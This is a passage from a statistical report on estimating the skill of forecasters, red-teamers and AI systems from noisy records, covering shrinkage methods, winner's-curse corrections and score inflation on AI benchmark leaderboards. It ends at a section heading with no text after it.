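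Even a strong correlation would not have shown that the accurate forecasters were right about the long run, because the skills needed to predict next year's test scores may not help much in estimating the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe.

A survey of AI forecasts for 2025 had a similar result. The research group Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 people. AI Digest, which organised the survey, recruited most of them through X and its newsletter. Half of them expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. On questions about AI tests, they were about as accurate as those who expected it later (p = 0.39). The two groups' average scores differed by 0.07 on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2.

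The median forecasts were very accurate on some questions and far off on others.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security challenges) | 62% | 82% |
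| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

In the same survey, the group made a FrontierMath forecast that on its own would suggest remarkable foresight, and a revenue forecast that on its own would suggest the group knew little about the industry.

Participants could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For SWE-Bench Verified, 87% of the ranges contained it, so people were slightly too cautious. For revenue, only 58% did, so they were too confident. A forecaster's confidence can therefore be about right on one kind of question and badly wrong on another.

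The individual rankings deserve little weight. Only ten questions had a usable outcome, including three about the risk levels that OpenAI assigned to its models. A ten-question record has a reliability of about 0.2, according to estimates from the Good Judgment Project. The figure could be higher here, because a numerical forecast may provide more information about skill than a probability for a yes-or-no question, or lower, because progress on one AI test tends to coincide with progress on others.

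Two people with established reputations did well. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third, and Peter Wildeford, a regular top forecaster, came 14th. One would expect this if skill persists, but a fair check would need the ranks of all the established forecasters who took part. The AI Digest has opened a survey for 2026. If enough people take part in both years, their scores could show how much skill at forecasting AI carries over from one year to the next.

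### AI systems and superforecasters

Evaluators that are AI systems now compete with the best human forecasters, and some have had spectacular successes. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), a start-up founder says that an AI system turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Alexander believes the story.

How much skill this profit shows depends on the number of bets. A gambler who staked everything on each of sixteen fair coin tosses would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of winning them all and turning $35 into about $2.3 million. With enough gamblers, at least one would probably succeed. If the system instead made thousands of small, unrelated bets, luck would be a very poor explanation for the same profit.

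The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench provides more systematic evidence by giving AI systems large numbers of questions and comparing their accuracy with that of superforecasters. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the leading system, made by Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (p = 0.41). If the two were equally accurate, a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, with p-values between 0.14 and 0.16.

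The benchmark compares AI systems with the superforecasters' median forecast, which is a demanding standard. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. An AI system that matches the superforecasters' median is therefore probably more accurate than a typical superforecaster.

The weak point is that the human forecasts date from 2024. AI systems in 2026 answered later questions, so the institute has to adjust statistically for how hard each set was, and it warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that a new round would only "reset the clock" on this flaw. The company also says language models have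 not matched superforecasters in its own client work, though it acknowledges the sample is small.

A more recent comparison avoids the problem by having people and AI systems forecast the same questions at about the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports on a contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

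The individual rankings still slightly favoured people. Professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the previous season. Alexander concluded in November, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), that AI systems now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions. In Alexander's view, the open problem is how far this success extends to less traditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

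Past records may be harder to use for AI systems than for people, because the version that earned the record may no longer exist. Cassi AI, for example, changed how its system gathers and organises information between January and July 2026, so the system at the top of the leaderboard was not quite the one that had competed at the start of the year. Before relying on a system's record, a buyer needs to know what has changed, and may have to test the current version on new questions.

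## Shrinkage: estimating every evaluator's skill from the whole field

A buyer comparing evaluators, human or AI, usually has much longer records for some than for others. Kelley's formula gives the discount for each score, but it requires the average skill in the field, the spread of skill and the noise in each score, which buyers seldom know in advance. *Shrinkage* means moving each estimate towards the field's average, and moving it further when the evidence for it is weaker. In *empirical Bayes* shrinkage, the buyer estimates the spread of skill from the field's scores.

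### Why pooling helps

The obvious way to estimate several people's skill is to take each person's score at face value. In 1961 the statisticians James and Stein published a formula that does better. It moves every score part of the way towards a common value, m:

**estimate = m + [1 − (J − 2)σ² / S] × (x − m)**

Here x is an evaluator's score, J is the number of evaluators, σ² is the noise variance shared by all evaluators, and S is the sum of their squared distances from m. The value of m can be any number chosen before seeing the scores. If there are at least three evaluators and the noise follows a bell curve, the shrunken estimates have a lower total squared error on average than the raw scores. Walters (2024), in *Empirical Bayes Methods in Labor Economics*, stresses that this is true for any set of skills. The skills don't have to follow a bell curve or lie near m, although the improvement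 is larger if m is close to their average.

The formula works because noise spreads the scores out. If skill varies around m with variance τ², S will be about J(τ² + σ²). The fraction (J − 2)σ²/S then estimates σ²/(τ² + σ²), the share of the variation that is noise. The James–Stein formula is therefore Kelley's formula with a reliability estimated from the scores. A badly wrong m does little harm, because it makes S very large and the formula then hardly changes the scores.

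Scientific American's *Stein's Paradox in Statistics* (1977) presents the result as an exception to the rule that the average of past events is the best guess about the future. Strangely, the quantities don't need to be related. Walters notes that Robbins, who founded empirical Bayes, had discussed pooling measurements of a butterfly in Ecuador, an oyster in Maryland and the temperature of a star. The formula would reduce the expected total error even then, but it is hard to think of a decision that depends on that total. A company that relies on 50 red-teamers has much more reason to care about the total error in its estimates of their skill.

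### The baseball test

Efron and Morris (1975) tried the method on 18 baseball players in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*. They predicted each player's batting average (the share of turns at bat that produced a hit) for the rest of the 1970 season from his average over his first 45 turns. They used the players' own mean as m, which requires at least four players and changes J − 2 to J − 3. They estimated that noise made up 79% of the variation, so each player's estimate kept only 21% of his distance from the mean.

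| Players, by early average | First 45 turns | Shrunken estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top three | .378 | .286 | .307 |
| Middle twelve | .259 | .262 | .254 |
| Bottom three | .178 | .244 | .267 |

The total squared error was 17.56 with the raw averages and 5.01 with the shrunken ones, on a scale where each player's noise has a variance of about 1. The shrunken estimate was closer for 15 of the 18 players.

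Efron and Morris recall that in 1972 the statistician John Tukey said such methods would reduce squared error by no more than 10% in practical situations. In the baseball data, they reduced it by 71%. Both figures can be right, because the reduction depends on how reliable the scores are. Walters shows that if skill and noise both follow bell curves, shrinkage should multiply the average squared error by the reliability of the scores. That means a reduction of about 79% at a reliability of 0.21, as in the baseball data, but only 10% at 0.9. Shrinkage therefore helps most with short, noisy records, which are common in red-teaming.

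### The procedure in four steps

The original James–Stein formula requires everyone's scores to be equally noisy. When records differ in length, the usual procedure, which Walters sets out for studies of schools and employers, has four steps:

1. Average the scores to get the field's mean.
2. Calculate the variance of the scores and subtract the average noise variance. What is left is the variance of skill, τ².
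3. Calculate each evaluator's own reliability, τ²/(τ² + σ²), where σ² is the noise variance for a record of that length.
4. Move each score towards the mean, so that the evaluator keeps a share of their lead equal to their reliability.

If step 2 gives a negative number, the scores vary no more than they would by luck alone. It is then best to set τ² to zero and give everyone the same estimate.

Suppose a company plants flaws in test systems and records what share of them each evaluator catches. Half the evaluators have been tested on 10 flaws each, and the other half on 200. The evaluators catch 60% on average, and their scores have a variance of 0.0226.

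For an evaluator who catches 60% of flaws, the noise variance over n flaws is 0.6 × 0.4/n. That is 0.024 for 10 flaws and 0.0012 for 200, which average 0.0126. Subtracting this average from the total variance of 0.0226 leaves a variance in skill of 0.01, or a standard deviation of 0.1.

One of the evaluators has caught 9 flaws out of 10, and another has caught 160 out of 200.

| | 9 of 10 | 160 of 200 |
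|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Noise variance | 0.024 | 0.0012 |
| Reliability | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Estimated skill | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Plausible range (95%) | 0.52–0.85 | 0.71–0.84 |

The evaluator with the lower score is probably better, but there is about a one in six chance that the other is better, because 10 flaws is a small sample.

This procedure is equivalent to adding 24 imaginary flaws to everyone's record, 60% of them caught, much as the gamma–Poisson estimate adds imaginary campaigns. The 24 flaws outweigh a record of 10 but hardly affect a record of 200. If the first evaluator caught 36 of the next 40 flaws, their catch rate would still be 90%, but their estimate would rise to 0.80 and they would take a narrow lead.

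The ranking also depends on how much skill varies. If the standard deviation of skill were above about 0.2, twice the figure in the example, the evaluator with 9 of 10 would rank above the one with 160 of 200. This spread is hard to measure in a small field. By Walters's formula, an estimate of 0.01 for the variance of skill would have a standard error of 0.008 with 20 evaluators and 0.0025 with 200. If the true variance were within one standard error of the 20-evaluator estimate, between 0.002 and 0.018, the evaluator with 160 of 200 would still rank higher, but the estimate for 9 of 10 would range from 0.62 to 0.73.

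Calculating the noise from each evaluator's own score is a mistake. Someone who caught 10 of 10 flaws would have a noise variance of 1 × 0/10, or zero, so their reliability would be 1 and the procedure would estimate that they catch every flaw. Using the field's average in the noise formula gives them a more sensible estimate of 0.72.

Efron and Morris found a similar reversal in real data on toxoplasmosis infection in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest measured rate was 29% above the rate expected for its age mix, but that figure had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, so shrinkage cut it to 3.5% and moved the city from first place to 12th. The second-place city's figure of 21% had a standard deviation of only 4 points, so shrinkage cut it only to 19%, and the city moved into first place.

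Shrunken estimates are good guesses about individual evaluators, but they understate how much skill varies across the field. In the contest between 200 evaluators, the standard deviation is 1 for skill, 1.8 for the raw scores and only about 0.55 for the shrunken estimates. Walters recommends using the figure from step 2 to judge how much skill varies.

### Tweedie's formula

The four steps multiply every lead by the same fraction when everyone's noise is equal. This is right if skill follows a bell curve, but otherwise the correct discount can vary along the scale. *Tweedie's formula*, which Robbins published in 1956 and credited to the statistician M.C.K. Tweedie, gives the correct discount for any distribution of skill:

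**estimate = x + σ² × (slope of the log density of scores at x)**

The density of scores at x is the proportion of evaluators per point of score near x. The slope of its logarithm is how fast the density rises or falls relative to its size. For example, if the density halves with each additional point, the slope is about −0.7.

The formula follows from treating the density of scores as a sum of bell curves, one for each level of skill θ (theta). At x, the slope of the curve centred on θ is its height times (θ − x)/σ². Adding up the slopes and dividing by the total height gives (m − x)/σ², where m is the average skill of the evaluators who scored x. Multiplying by σ² and adding x gives m.

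The density usually falls above the middle of the field, so the slope there is negative and the estimate is lower than the score. In the contest of 200, where skill does follow a bell curve, the slope at the top score of 4.95 is −4.95/3.25, or −1.52. The estimate is 4.95 − 2.25 × 1.52, or about 1.5, the same as with Kelley's formula.

*Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) presents the formula as a simple correction for the tendency of the largest few estimates to be much too high. Like Kelley's formula, it needs no further adjustment for having picked the top evaluator, as long as the noise is normal, of known size and independent between evaluators. Geneticists have the same problem when they select the gene variants with the largest estimated effects. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse* calls it amazing that the formula works without knowledge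 of the distribution of true effects. It needs only the density of the observed estimates.

But the density is hard to measure at the extremes, where there are few scores. Suppose an organiser of the contest of 200 estimates the slope at a given score by comparing the number of people who scored up to one point above it with the number who scored up to one point below. At a score of 1.8, those groups would have about 20 and 34 people. The slope is the logarithm of 20/34, or −0.53, and the estimated skill is 0.61. One more person in the upper group would raise the estimate only to 0.72.

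Around a score of 4.5, about one person would be above and four below, which gives an estimate of 1.4. With two people above, the estimate would be 2.9, and with nobody above, the formula would give no answer. Statisticians reduce this problem by fitting a smooth curve to the counts, but the estimates for the highest scores then depend heavily on the shape of the curve they choose. Robbins's formula for counts has the same weakness when it estimates the skill of a star red-teamer.

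### Four ways to rank the same evaluators

Organisers often want a list of the best few evaluators rather than an estimate for everyone. *Invidious Comparisons* (Gu and Koenker, 2023) studies how to choose such a list from noisy scores. All the sensible methods produce the same order if everyone's scores are equally noisy, but they can disagree when some scores are noisier than others. The table extends the earlier example with a third evaluator, who has caught 1,400 of 2,000 planted flaws.

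| Record | Score | Chance that an average evaluator would do as well | Estimated skill | Chance of being in the top 10% for skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | **0.90** | 5% | 0.69 | 32% |
| 160 of 200 | 0.80 | about one in a billion | **0.78** | **94%** |
| 1,400 of 2,000 | 0.70 | **far below one in a billion** | 0.70 | 0.4% |

Each column puts the three evaluators in a different order. Raw scores favour short records, while the *p-values* in the second column favour long ones. The third evaluator's p-value is very strong evidence that they are better than average, but a long record can provide such evidence even for someone who is only slightly better.

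Shrunken estimates are the right basis for hiring a group with the highest possible average skill. An organiser who wants to name as many of the true top 10% as possible can use the last column instead. In that column, the evaluator with 9 of 10 moves ahead of the one with 1,400 of 2,000, because someone with a short record might still be exceptional, while the longer record almost rules that out.

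Gu and Koenker compared how well the methods identified the least effective 1% of teachers in simulations based on test-score data for about 11,000 teachers in Los Angeles. Of the teachers chosen by p-value, 63% did not belong in that group, compared with 30% of those chosen by raw score and 28% of those chosen by standard shrinkage.

### How few can be named with confidence

Even the best method makes many mistakes if the scores are noisy. Gu and Koenker consider a field where skill and noise both follow bell curves and an organiser names the top 10% by score. If the scores have a reliability of 0.5, about 53% of the people named are not in the top 10% for skill. This falls only to 32% at a reliability of 0.8. Knowing the exact distribution of skill would not help, because the scores don't contain enough information.

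An organiser can instead limit the share of wrong names and accept a shorter list. Gu and Koenker tried this with death rates at 3,230 American kidney dialysis centres from 2004 to 2006. The official rating system gives its highest grade to the best 22%, which would be 711 of these centres. They estimated that about 43% of the 711 would not deserve the grade, whether they ranked the centres by raw results or by standard shrinkage. When they limited wrong names to 20% of the list, it fell to 230 centres.

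The grades were also unstable. The centres were regraded every three years, and only 44% of those with the top grade kept it in the next period. Some centres may have become worse, but we would also expect this result if many had earned the top grade partly by luck.

These figures count a near miss as a full mistake. Coey and Hung (2023), in *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization*, argue that this is too pessimistic for a decision-maker who wants the selected group to have the highest possible total value. A slightly wrong estimate of the field's mean or spread changes the selection only among people close to the cut-off. There are few of them, and swapping one for another barely changes the total value. The loss from not knowing the field's exact distribution of skill therefore shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of candidates, whereas the error in the estimated distribution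 typically shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of that number.

Coey and Hung checked this with simulations based on 4,677 internet experiments and found that the losses were modest. But they measured the loss relative to someone who knows the distribution of skill, not someone who knows each candidate's skill. Their result therefore shows that shrinkage makes nearly the best use of the scores, but the scores may still not be good enough to identify the best candidates.

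### Testing a selection rule without a model of skill

A shrinkage rule can still choose badly if the assumed distribution of skill is wrong. *Compound Selection Decisions* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to check a rule without assuming any distribution. In its setup, a decision-maker selects everyone above some threshold and gains each selected person's true value minus a cost. The simplest estimate of the total gain adds up the selected people's scores and subtracts the costs, but this estimate is too high because some people passed the threshold by luck.

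Chen and colleagues correct this with a result of Stein's about normally distributed noise. If everyone has the same noise and the same threshold, the total is on average too high by:

**number of candidates × σ² × density of scores at the threshold**

Suppose a company hires everyone who scores above 2 in the contest of 200, and there are no costs. About 27 people pass, with a combined score of about 78. The density of scores at 2 is about 0.12 per point, so the correction is 200 × 2.25 × 0.12, or 54. That leaves a combined skill of about 24, or 0.9 per person, compared with an average score of 2.9.

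The method has to estimate the density from scores close to the threshold, which introduces a small bias. Chen and colleagues therefore call it ASSURE, for "almost SURE", where SURE is Stein's unbiased risk estimate. It has an advantage over applying Tweedie's formula to a single winner, because far more scores usually lie near a hiring threshold than near the top.

A company could use the method to compare selection rules based on raw scores, p-values or shrinkage, and choose the one with the highest estimated gain. With enough evaluators, the chosen rule will do about as well as the best rule compared, even if the model behind the shrinkage rule is wrong. This comparison is useful because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a method that estimates values more accurately does not necessarily select better. But with only 20 evaluators, the estimated gains may be too noisy to show which rule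 is best. The main method also assumes normal noise, so it would not suit a campaign where most people find nothing. The paper does include an extension to Poisson counts.

### Objections to shrinkage

Evaluators who lose their lead to shrinkage often have reason to complain that the procedure compared them with the wrong group. Suppose the evaluator who caught 9 of 10 flaws is a professional, and professionals catch 80% of flaws on average with the same spread of skill. The estimate is then 0.84 instead of 0.69.

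The usual remedy is to shrink each score towards the average for people with similar qualifications and experience. A regression can estimate that average from the whole field. Organisers should choose which characteristics to use before they see the scores, or they could justify almost any ranking. They also need enough people in each group, because an average based on three professionals is very noisy. It may be better to pool a group that small with everyone else.

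Shrinking every estimate toward the average of the whole field can be too generous to short records if record length depends on skill. Companies tend to give more work to red-teamers who do well, so people with long records may be better. Suppose evaluators tested on 200 flaws catch 70% on average and those tested on 10 catch 50%. Comparing evaluators only with others whose records are equally long lowers the estimate for someone who caught 9 of 10 from 0.69 to 0.61 and raises the estimate for someone who caught 160 of 200 from 0.78 to 0.79.

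Walters warns that when skill and noise are related in this way, the standard procedure may perform poorly and the James–Stein guarantee may no longer apply. One solution is to shrink estimates separately within groups whose records are equally noisy, if each group is large enough. Another is to let the average and spread of skill change smoothly with the amount of noise, an approach Chen and colleagues include among their models.

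Shrinkage can also underrate someone who really is exceptional. Efron and Morris deliberately included Roberto Clemente, an outstanding hitter, in their baseball test. Shrinkage reduced his early average of .400 to an estimate of .290, but he hit .346 for the rest of the season. For evaluators who have examined 10 flaws, shrinkage has a larger expected error than the raw score if their true detection rate is above about 81% or below about 39%. If skill follows a bell curve, only about 4% of evaluators fall outside that range, but they include the people an organiser may most want to find. Walters accepts that someone who cares about one case, and fears a large error in it, might reasonably prefer the raw score.

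Efron and Morris's remedy is to limit how far shrinkage can move any estimate. With a fairly tight limit, Clemente's estimate was .351, very close to his later average. The total error for all 18 players was a third of the error from raw averages, slightly worse than with full shrinkage. A looser limit gave Clemente .334 and reduced the total error to about a quarter of the raw averages' error, which was better than full shrinkage.

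The limit can also keep an estimate too close to a misleading score. Thurman Munson began the season at .178 and hit .316 afterwards. Full shrinkage raised his estimate to .244, but the tighter limit held it at .218. His early score was mostly bad luck, but nothing in the 45 turns could have distinguished it from a lack of skill. Clemente's earlier seasons, by contrast, had already shown that he was exceptional, so the best protection for an outlier is to use all of their past results. If the field is known to contain a few people of extraordinary skill, a heavy-tailed model will also discount their scores less.

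Newcomers perhaps have the strongest complaint about shrinkage. A newcomer who catches 9 of 10 flaws gets an estimate of 0.69, while a veteran who catches 180 of 200, also 90%, gets 0.87. If the company invites back only the people with the highest estimates, the newcomer may never get to build a longer record.

The estimate is not biased against newcomers as a group. If the model is right, newcomers who catch 9 of 10 flaws will catch 69% on average in future, and shrinkage raises the estimate for those who catch only 3 of 10 to 51%. But an unbiased prediction is not always a fair basis for sharing out rewards or opportunities. A company can pay full value for past finds and use shrunken estimates only to predict future results.

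It can also reserve some places for newcomers who have a good chance of being exceptional. The newcomer with 9 of 10 has a 32% chance of being in the top 10%, compared with 0.4% for the veteran who caught 1,400 of 2,000, although the two have nearly the same estimated skill. Testing the newcomer on another 90 planted flaws would remove much of the uncertainty. If they caught 81, their estimated skill would rise to 0.84.

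## Correcting the estimate for a winner already chosen

The simplest way to correct a winner's score is to set it aside and test the winner again, for example by giving the newcomer 90 more planted flaws. The new results didn't affect who was chosen, so the new score is right on average however skill varies in the field. Shrinkage doesn't guarantee this for the top scorers. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) simulated choosing the best neighbourhoods in American cities from noisy data. The ranges from empirical Bayes, which assumed a bell curve, contained the true values of the chosen neighbourhoods as little as 1% of the time in some cities and more than 80% in others.

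### Choosing on one set of tasks and scoring on another

If a new test isn't possible, an organiser can choose the winner using the old results from half of the tasks and estimate the winner's skill from the other half. This removes the winner's curse but makes both the choice and the estimate less precise.

Suppose two evaluators each examine 100 systems with planted flaws, and their true detection rates are 70% and 60%. Berman and colleagues give a formula for the expected regret:

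**expected regret = gap in skill × chance that luck reverses the gap**

With 100 results, the worse evaluator scores higher by luck about 7% of the time, so the expected regret is 0.7 percentage points. With 50 results, those figures rise to about 15% and 1.5 points. If the better evaluator wins, the margin of error on their detection rate is also larger with 50 results, at about 13 points compared with 9 for 100.

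The loss can be larger with more candidates. Andrews and colleagues examined JOBSTART, a trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 American sites. In their simulations, using half the data to pick the best site reduced the average true benefit of the chosen site by more than a quarter.

*Cross-fitting* recovers some of the lost precision. The organiser chooses a winner on the first half and scores that person on the second, then swaps the halves and averages the two scores. But the organiser may choose a different person each time, in which case the average doesn't describe either of them.

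Splitting a record is useless when it contains only one find. If the find falls in the half used for choosing, the other half contains no finds and the estimated rate is zero. If it falls in the other half, there is no reason to choose this person. A single new campaign doesn't help much either, because in the example with 1,000 red-teamers, someone with one find has a 79% chance of finding nothing next time. It would take about 40 campaigns to measure a rate of 0.25 finds per campaign with a standard error of a third of that rate.

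### What it means to condition on having won

Andrews and colleagues offer a correction that uses all the data both to choose the winner and to estimate their skill. If we repeated a contest many times and kept only the repeats in which the same person won and the rivals' scores were unchanged, the winner's score would always be above the runner-up's. If noise follows a bell curve, these winning scores follow a *truncated normal distribution*, a bell curve with everything below the runner-up's score cut off.

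The corrected estimate is the level of skill at which the actual score would be the median of these winning scores. If the winner scored x, the runner-up scored r and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, it is the value of θ that solves:

**[1 − Φ((x − θ)/σ)] / [1 − Φ((r − θ)/σ)] = 1/2**

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal draw is below z. The numerator is the chance of scoring above x, and the denominator is the chance of beating the runner-up. Replacing 1/2 with 0.025 and 0.975 gives the ends of a 95% range. The table shows the results for various leads, assuming everyone's luck is independent. All values are in standard deviations of noise.

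| Winner's lead over the runner-up | Corrected estimate | Plausible range (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Same as the score | 2.0 below the score to 2.0 above |
| 1 | 0.3 below the score | 3.9 below to 1.9 above |
| 0.5 | 1.1 below | 7.5 below to 1.8 above |
| 0.1 | 6.8 below | 36.9 below to 1.0 above |

Without any correction, the range would run from 2.0 below the score to 2.0 above it. A clear winner needs almost no correction, but a narrow win produces an absurdly wide range. A very weak evaluator who won would almost certainly have won by a tiny margin, so a tiny margin is what we would expect if the winner were very weak. Such an evaluator would be extremely unlikely to win, but the calculation leaves this out because it considers only contests that the evaluator won.

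The clear winner in the JOBSTART trial was a centre in San Jose, which raised participants' earnings by more than $6,500 over two years. The other 12 sites had small effects that were not statistically significant. In simulations of such a trial, the raw estimate for the best site was too high about 85% of the time, and its 95% range contained the true effect only about 80% of the time. But when Andrews and colleagues applied their correction to the real results, it changed little.

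The US government later copied the San Jose programme at 12 other sites, where it had no clear effect on earnings. The gap in results was too large for the winner's curse alone to explain. Andrews and colleagues suggest that the original centre may have had links with local employers that the other sites lacked. Similarly, if a star evaluator does badly in a new job, the cause may be the new conditions rather than the end of a lucky streak.

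### The hybrid method

Andrews and colleagues developed a *hybrid* method to avoid extremely wide ranges. It starts with ranges wide enough that, with very high probability, every candidate's true value falls inside its own range. It then applies the conditional correction, but considers only values inside the winner's initial range. The method reserves a small part of the permitted 5% error rate for the chance that the initial ranges are wrong.

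Berman and colleagues tested the hybrid method with initial ranges set to fail 0.5% of the time. At that setting, with 200 equally noisy evaluators, the final range can extend at most about 4.2 standard deviations of noise below the winner's score, however narrow the win.

Andrews and colleagues applied both methods to neighbourhoods in the 50 largest American urban areas. They picked the neighbourhoods that seemed best for the later incomes of children from poor families, and compared them with those where families with housing vouchers already lived. The figures are averages over the 50 areas, in percentiles of adult income.

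| Method | Estimated gain | Width of 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.25 | 1.13 |
| Hybrid | 10.27 | 3.58 |
| Conditional | 8.19 | 21.46 |

The hybrid ranges are much shorter because their guarantee is weaker. A 95% conditional range is right in at least 95% of the contests that any particular person wins. A 95% hybrid range is right in at least 95% of contests overall, but it could be wrong more often when certain people win. A company that hires the winner every year can reasonably accept the overall guarantee, while someone assessing one named winner may want the stronger one. Andrews and colleagues recommend the hybrid method unless someone specifically needs the conditional guarantee.

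### Ignoring candidates who are far behind

Zrnic and Fithian's "zoom" correction has the same overall guarantee as the hybrid method. The traditional approach makes the winner's range wide enough to be safe even if all the candidates are equally good. For 200 candidates with independent, normally distributed noise, this means 3.7 standard deviations on either side of the score instead of the usual 2.0. The zoom correction widens the range only to allow for candidates who could plausibly have won. If ten are nearly tied and the other 190 are far behind, the range extends about 2.8 standard deviations either way. If the winner is far ahead of everyone, the range is almost the same as the uncorrected one.

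The hybrid method's range never quite matches the uncorrected one, because the method always reserves part of its error rate for the initial ranges. The zoom correction also works when candidates' luck is related in unknown ways, as it may be when everyone examines the same systems. But it gives only a range, so a single corrected score has to come from another method.

Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, achieve the stronger guarantee with much shorter ranges by making the choice of winner slightly random. Each candidate's chance of selection is proportional to:

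**e^(score / temperature)**

A low temperature makes the top scorer very likely to win. The organiser sets the temperature by deciding how far below the top score the chosen evaluator may score on average. Suppose there are 200 evaluators and the organiser accepts an average loss of 0.1 standard deviations of the scores. An evaluator 0.05 standard deviations behind the leader then has about 7% of the leader's chance of being chosen, and one 0.2 behind has practically no chance.

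The randomness helps because it removes the sharp cut-off at the runner-up's score. Someone with a slightly lower score could still have won, and the organiser knows exactly how likely that was. In one simulation, the ordinary conditional ranges were about six times as long as the randomised method's (496% longer). Splitting the data gave ranges about as long as the randomised method's but chose noticeably worse candidates. The zoom ranges were longer and did not meet the conditional guarantee, though they were not designed to.

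The randomised method isn't suitable for a winner already chosen on score alone. Organisers have to adopt it before they announce the result, and they may find it hard to explain to a top scorer why someone else won the prize by lottery.

### AI leaderboards

The most detailed application to AI is the study by Xu and colleagues of leaderboards that rank language models, or programs built on them, by their average score on a set of tasks. The study uses a *bootstrap*, which estimates the effect of luck by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing results:

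1. Draw a random sample of the tasks, with repeats allowed, and keep every model's result on each task drawn. For a benchmark of 500 tasks, Xu and colleagues draw 268.
2. Rank the models again on this sample.
3. Subtract the new winner's score on the full benchmark from its score on the sample.
4. Repeat 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because scores on 268 tasks are noisier than scores on 500.

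The result is the estimated inflation of the top score. The same steps provide an adjustment for second place, third place and so on.

The samples are smaller than the benchmark because full-sized samples would lead us to underestimate how often luck decides the winner. If two models are equally good, one will probably have scored slightly higher on the original tasks by luck, and full-sized samples tend to preserve this lead as if it reflected skill. Smaller samples are noisier, so the lead matters less.

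SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI systems can fix 500 real software problems. A February 2026 snapshot had 173 entries, with two tied for first place at 79.2%. The bootstrap reduced both scores by 0.9 percentage points, to 78.3%. That correction is small relative to the scores, but it is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025.

The order of the leaders is also very uncertain. The two joint leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the samples, and the third-placed system in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues calculated a range of plausible ranks for each system and put systems in the same tier if their ranges all shared at least one rank. The top tier contained 13 of the 173 systems.

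The study's 14 adjustments for first place range from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and seven exceed one point. Two or more models share the top tier on 12 of the benchmarks. The table shows some of the results.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Adjusted | Models in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench (users' requests) | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
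| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 71.2% | 9 |
| Tau2 Telecom (customer service) | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 1 |
| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| LiveBench (following instructions) | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |

The two benchmarks with 50 tasks have the largest adjustments. Xu and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to reduce the inflation to half a point and about 10,000 to reduce it to a quarter of a point.

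### How well the leaderboard correction works

To test the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half at random 200 times. They ranked the models on one half, corrected the top model's score and compared it with that model's score on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score across the 14 benchmarks from 2.38 points to 0.73. It did less well on the shortest tests. On LiveBench, where each half had only 25 tasks, it removed 4.6 points of a 7.8-point overstatement.

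They also simulated leaderboards similar to SWE-bench Verified, in which they knew every model's true ability, and compared several corrections. The table shows how many percentage points the winner's score was from its true value after each correction.

| Correction | Average overstatement | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Bootstrap with smaller samples | 0.21 | 1.55 |
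| Standard bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Empirical Bayes | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Repeated splitting | 0.06 | 1.64 |

Repeated splitting came closest to removing the overstatement, but its adjustments varied more across leaderboards, so its typical error was slightly larger than the smaller-sample bootstrap's. Even the best method reduced typical error by only about a fifth, because most of the error was ordinary noise that no correction can remove.

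Empirical Bayes did surprisingly poorly, given its success with baseball players. One likely reason is that the 173 models differed so widely that the scores were very reliable across the field as a whole. Shrinkage therefore barely changed the leaders' scores, even though the leaders were nearly tied.

The smaller-sample bootstrap can also correct too much. Xu and colleagues simulated two models that solve 60% and 50% of 500 tasks. The better model almost always wins, so picking the winner inflates its score by less than 0.01 points, but the method subtracts about 0.18. The error is small, and it at least understates a clear leader's score rather than inflating it.

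The size of the top tier is less certain than the size of the correction. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 software projects, and a system that is good at one task from a project may be good at the others. When Xu and colleagues let all the tasks from each project vary together, the correction for first place hardly changed, but the top tier shrank from 13 systems to four.

### When the evaluator was tuned on the test

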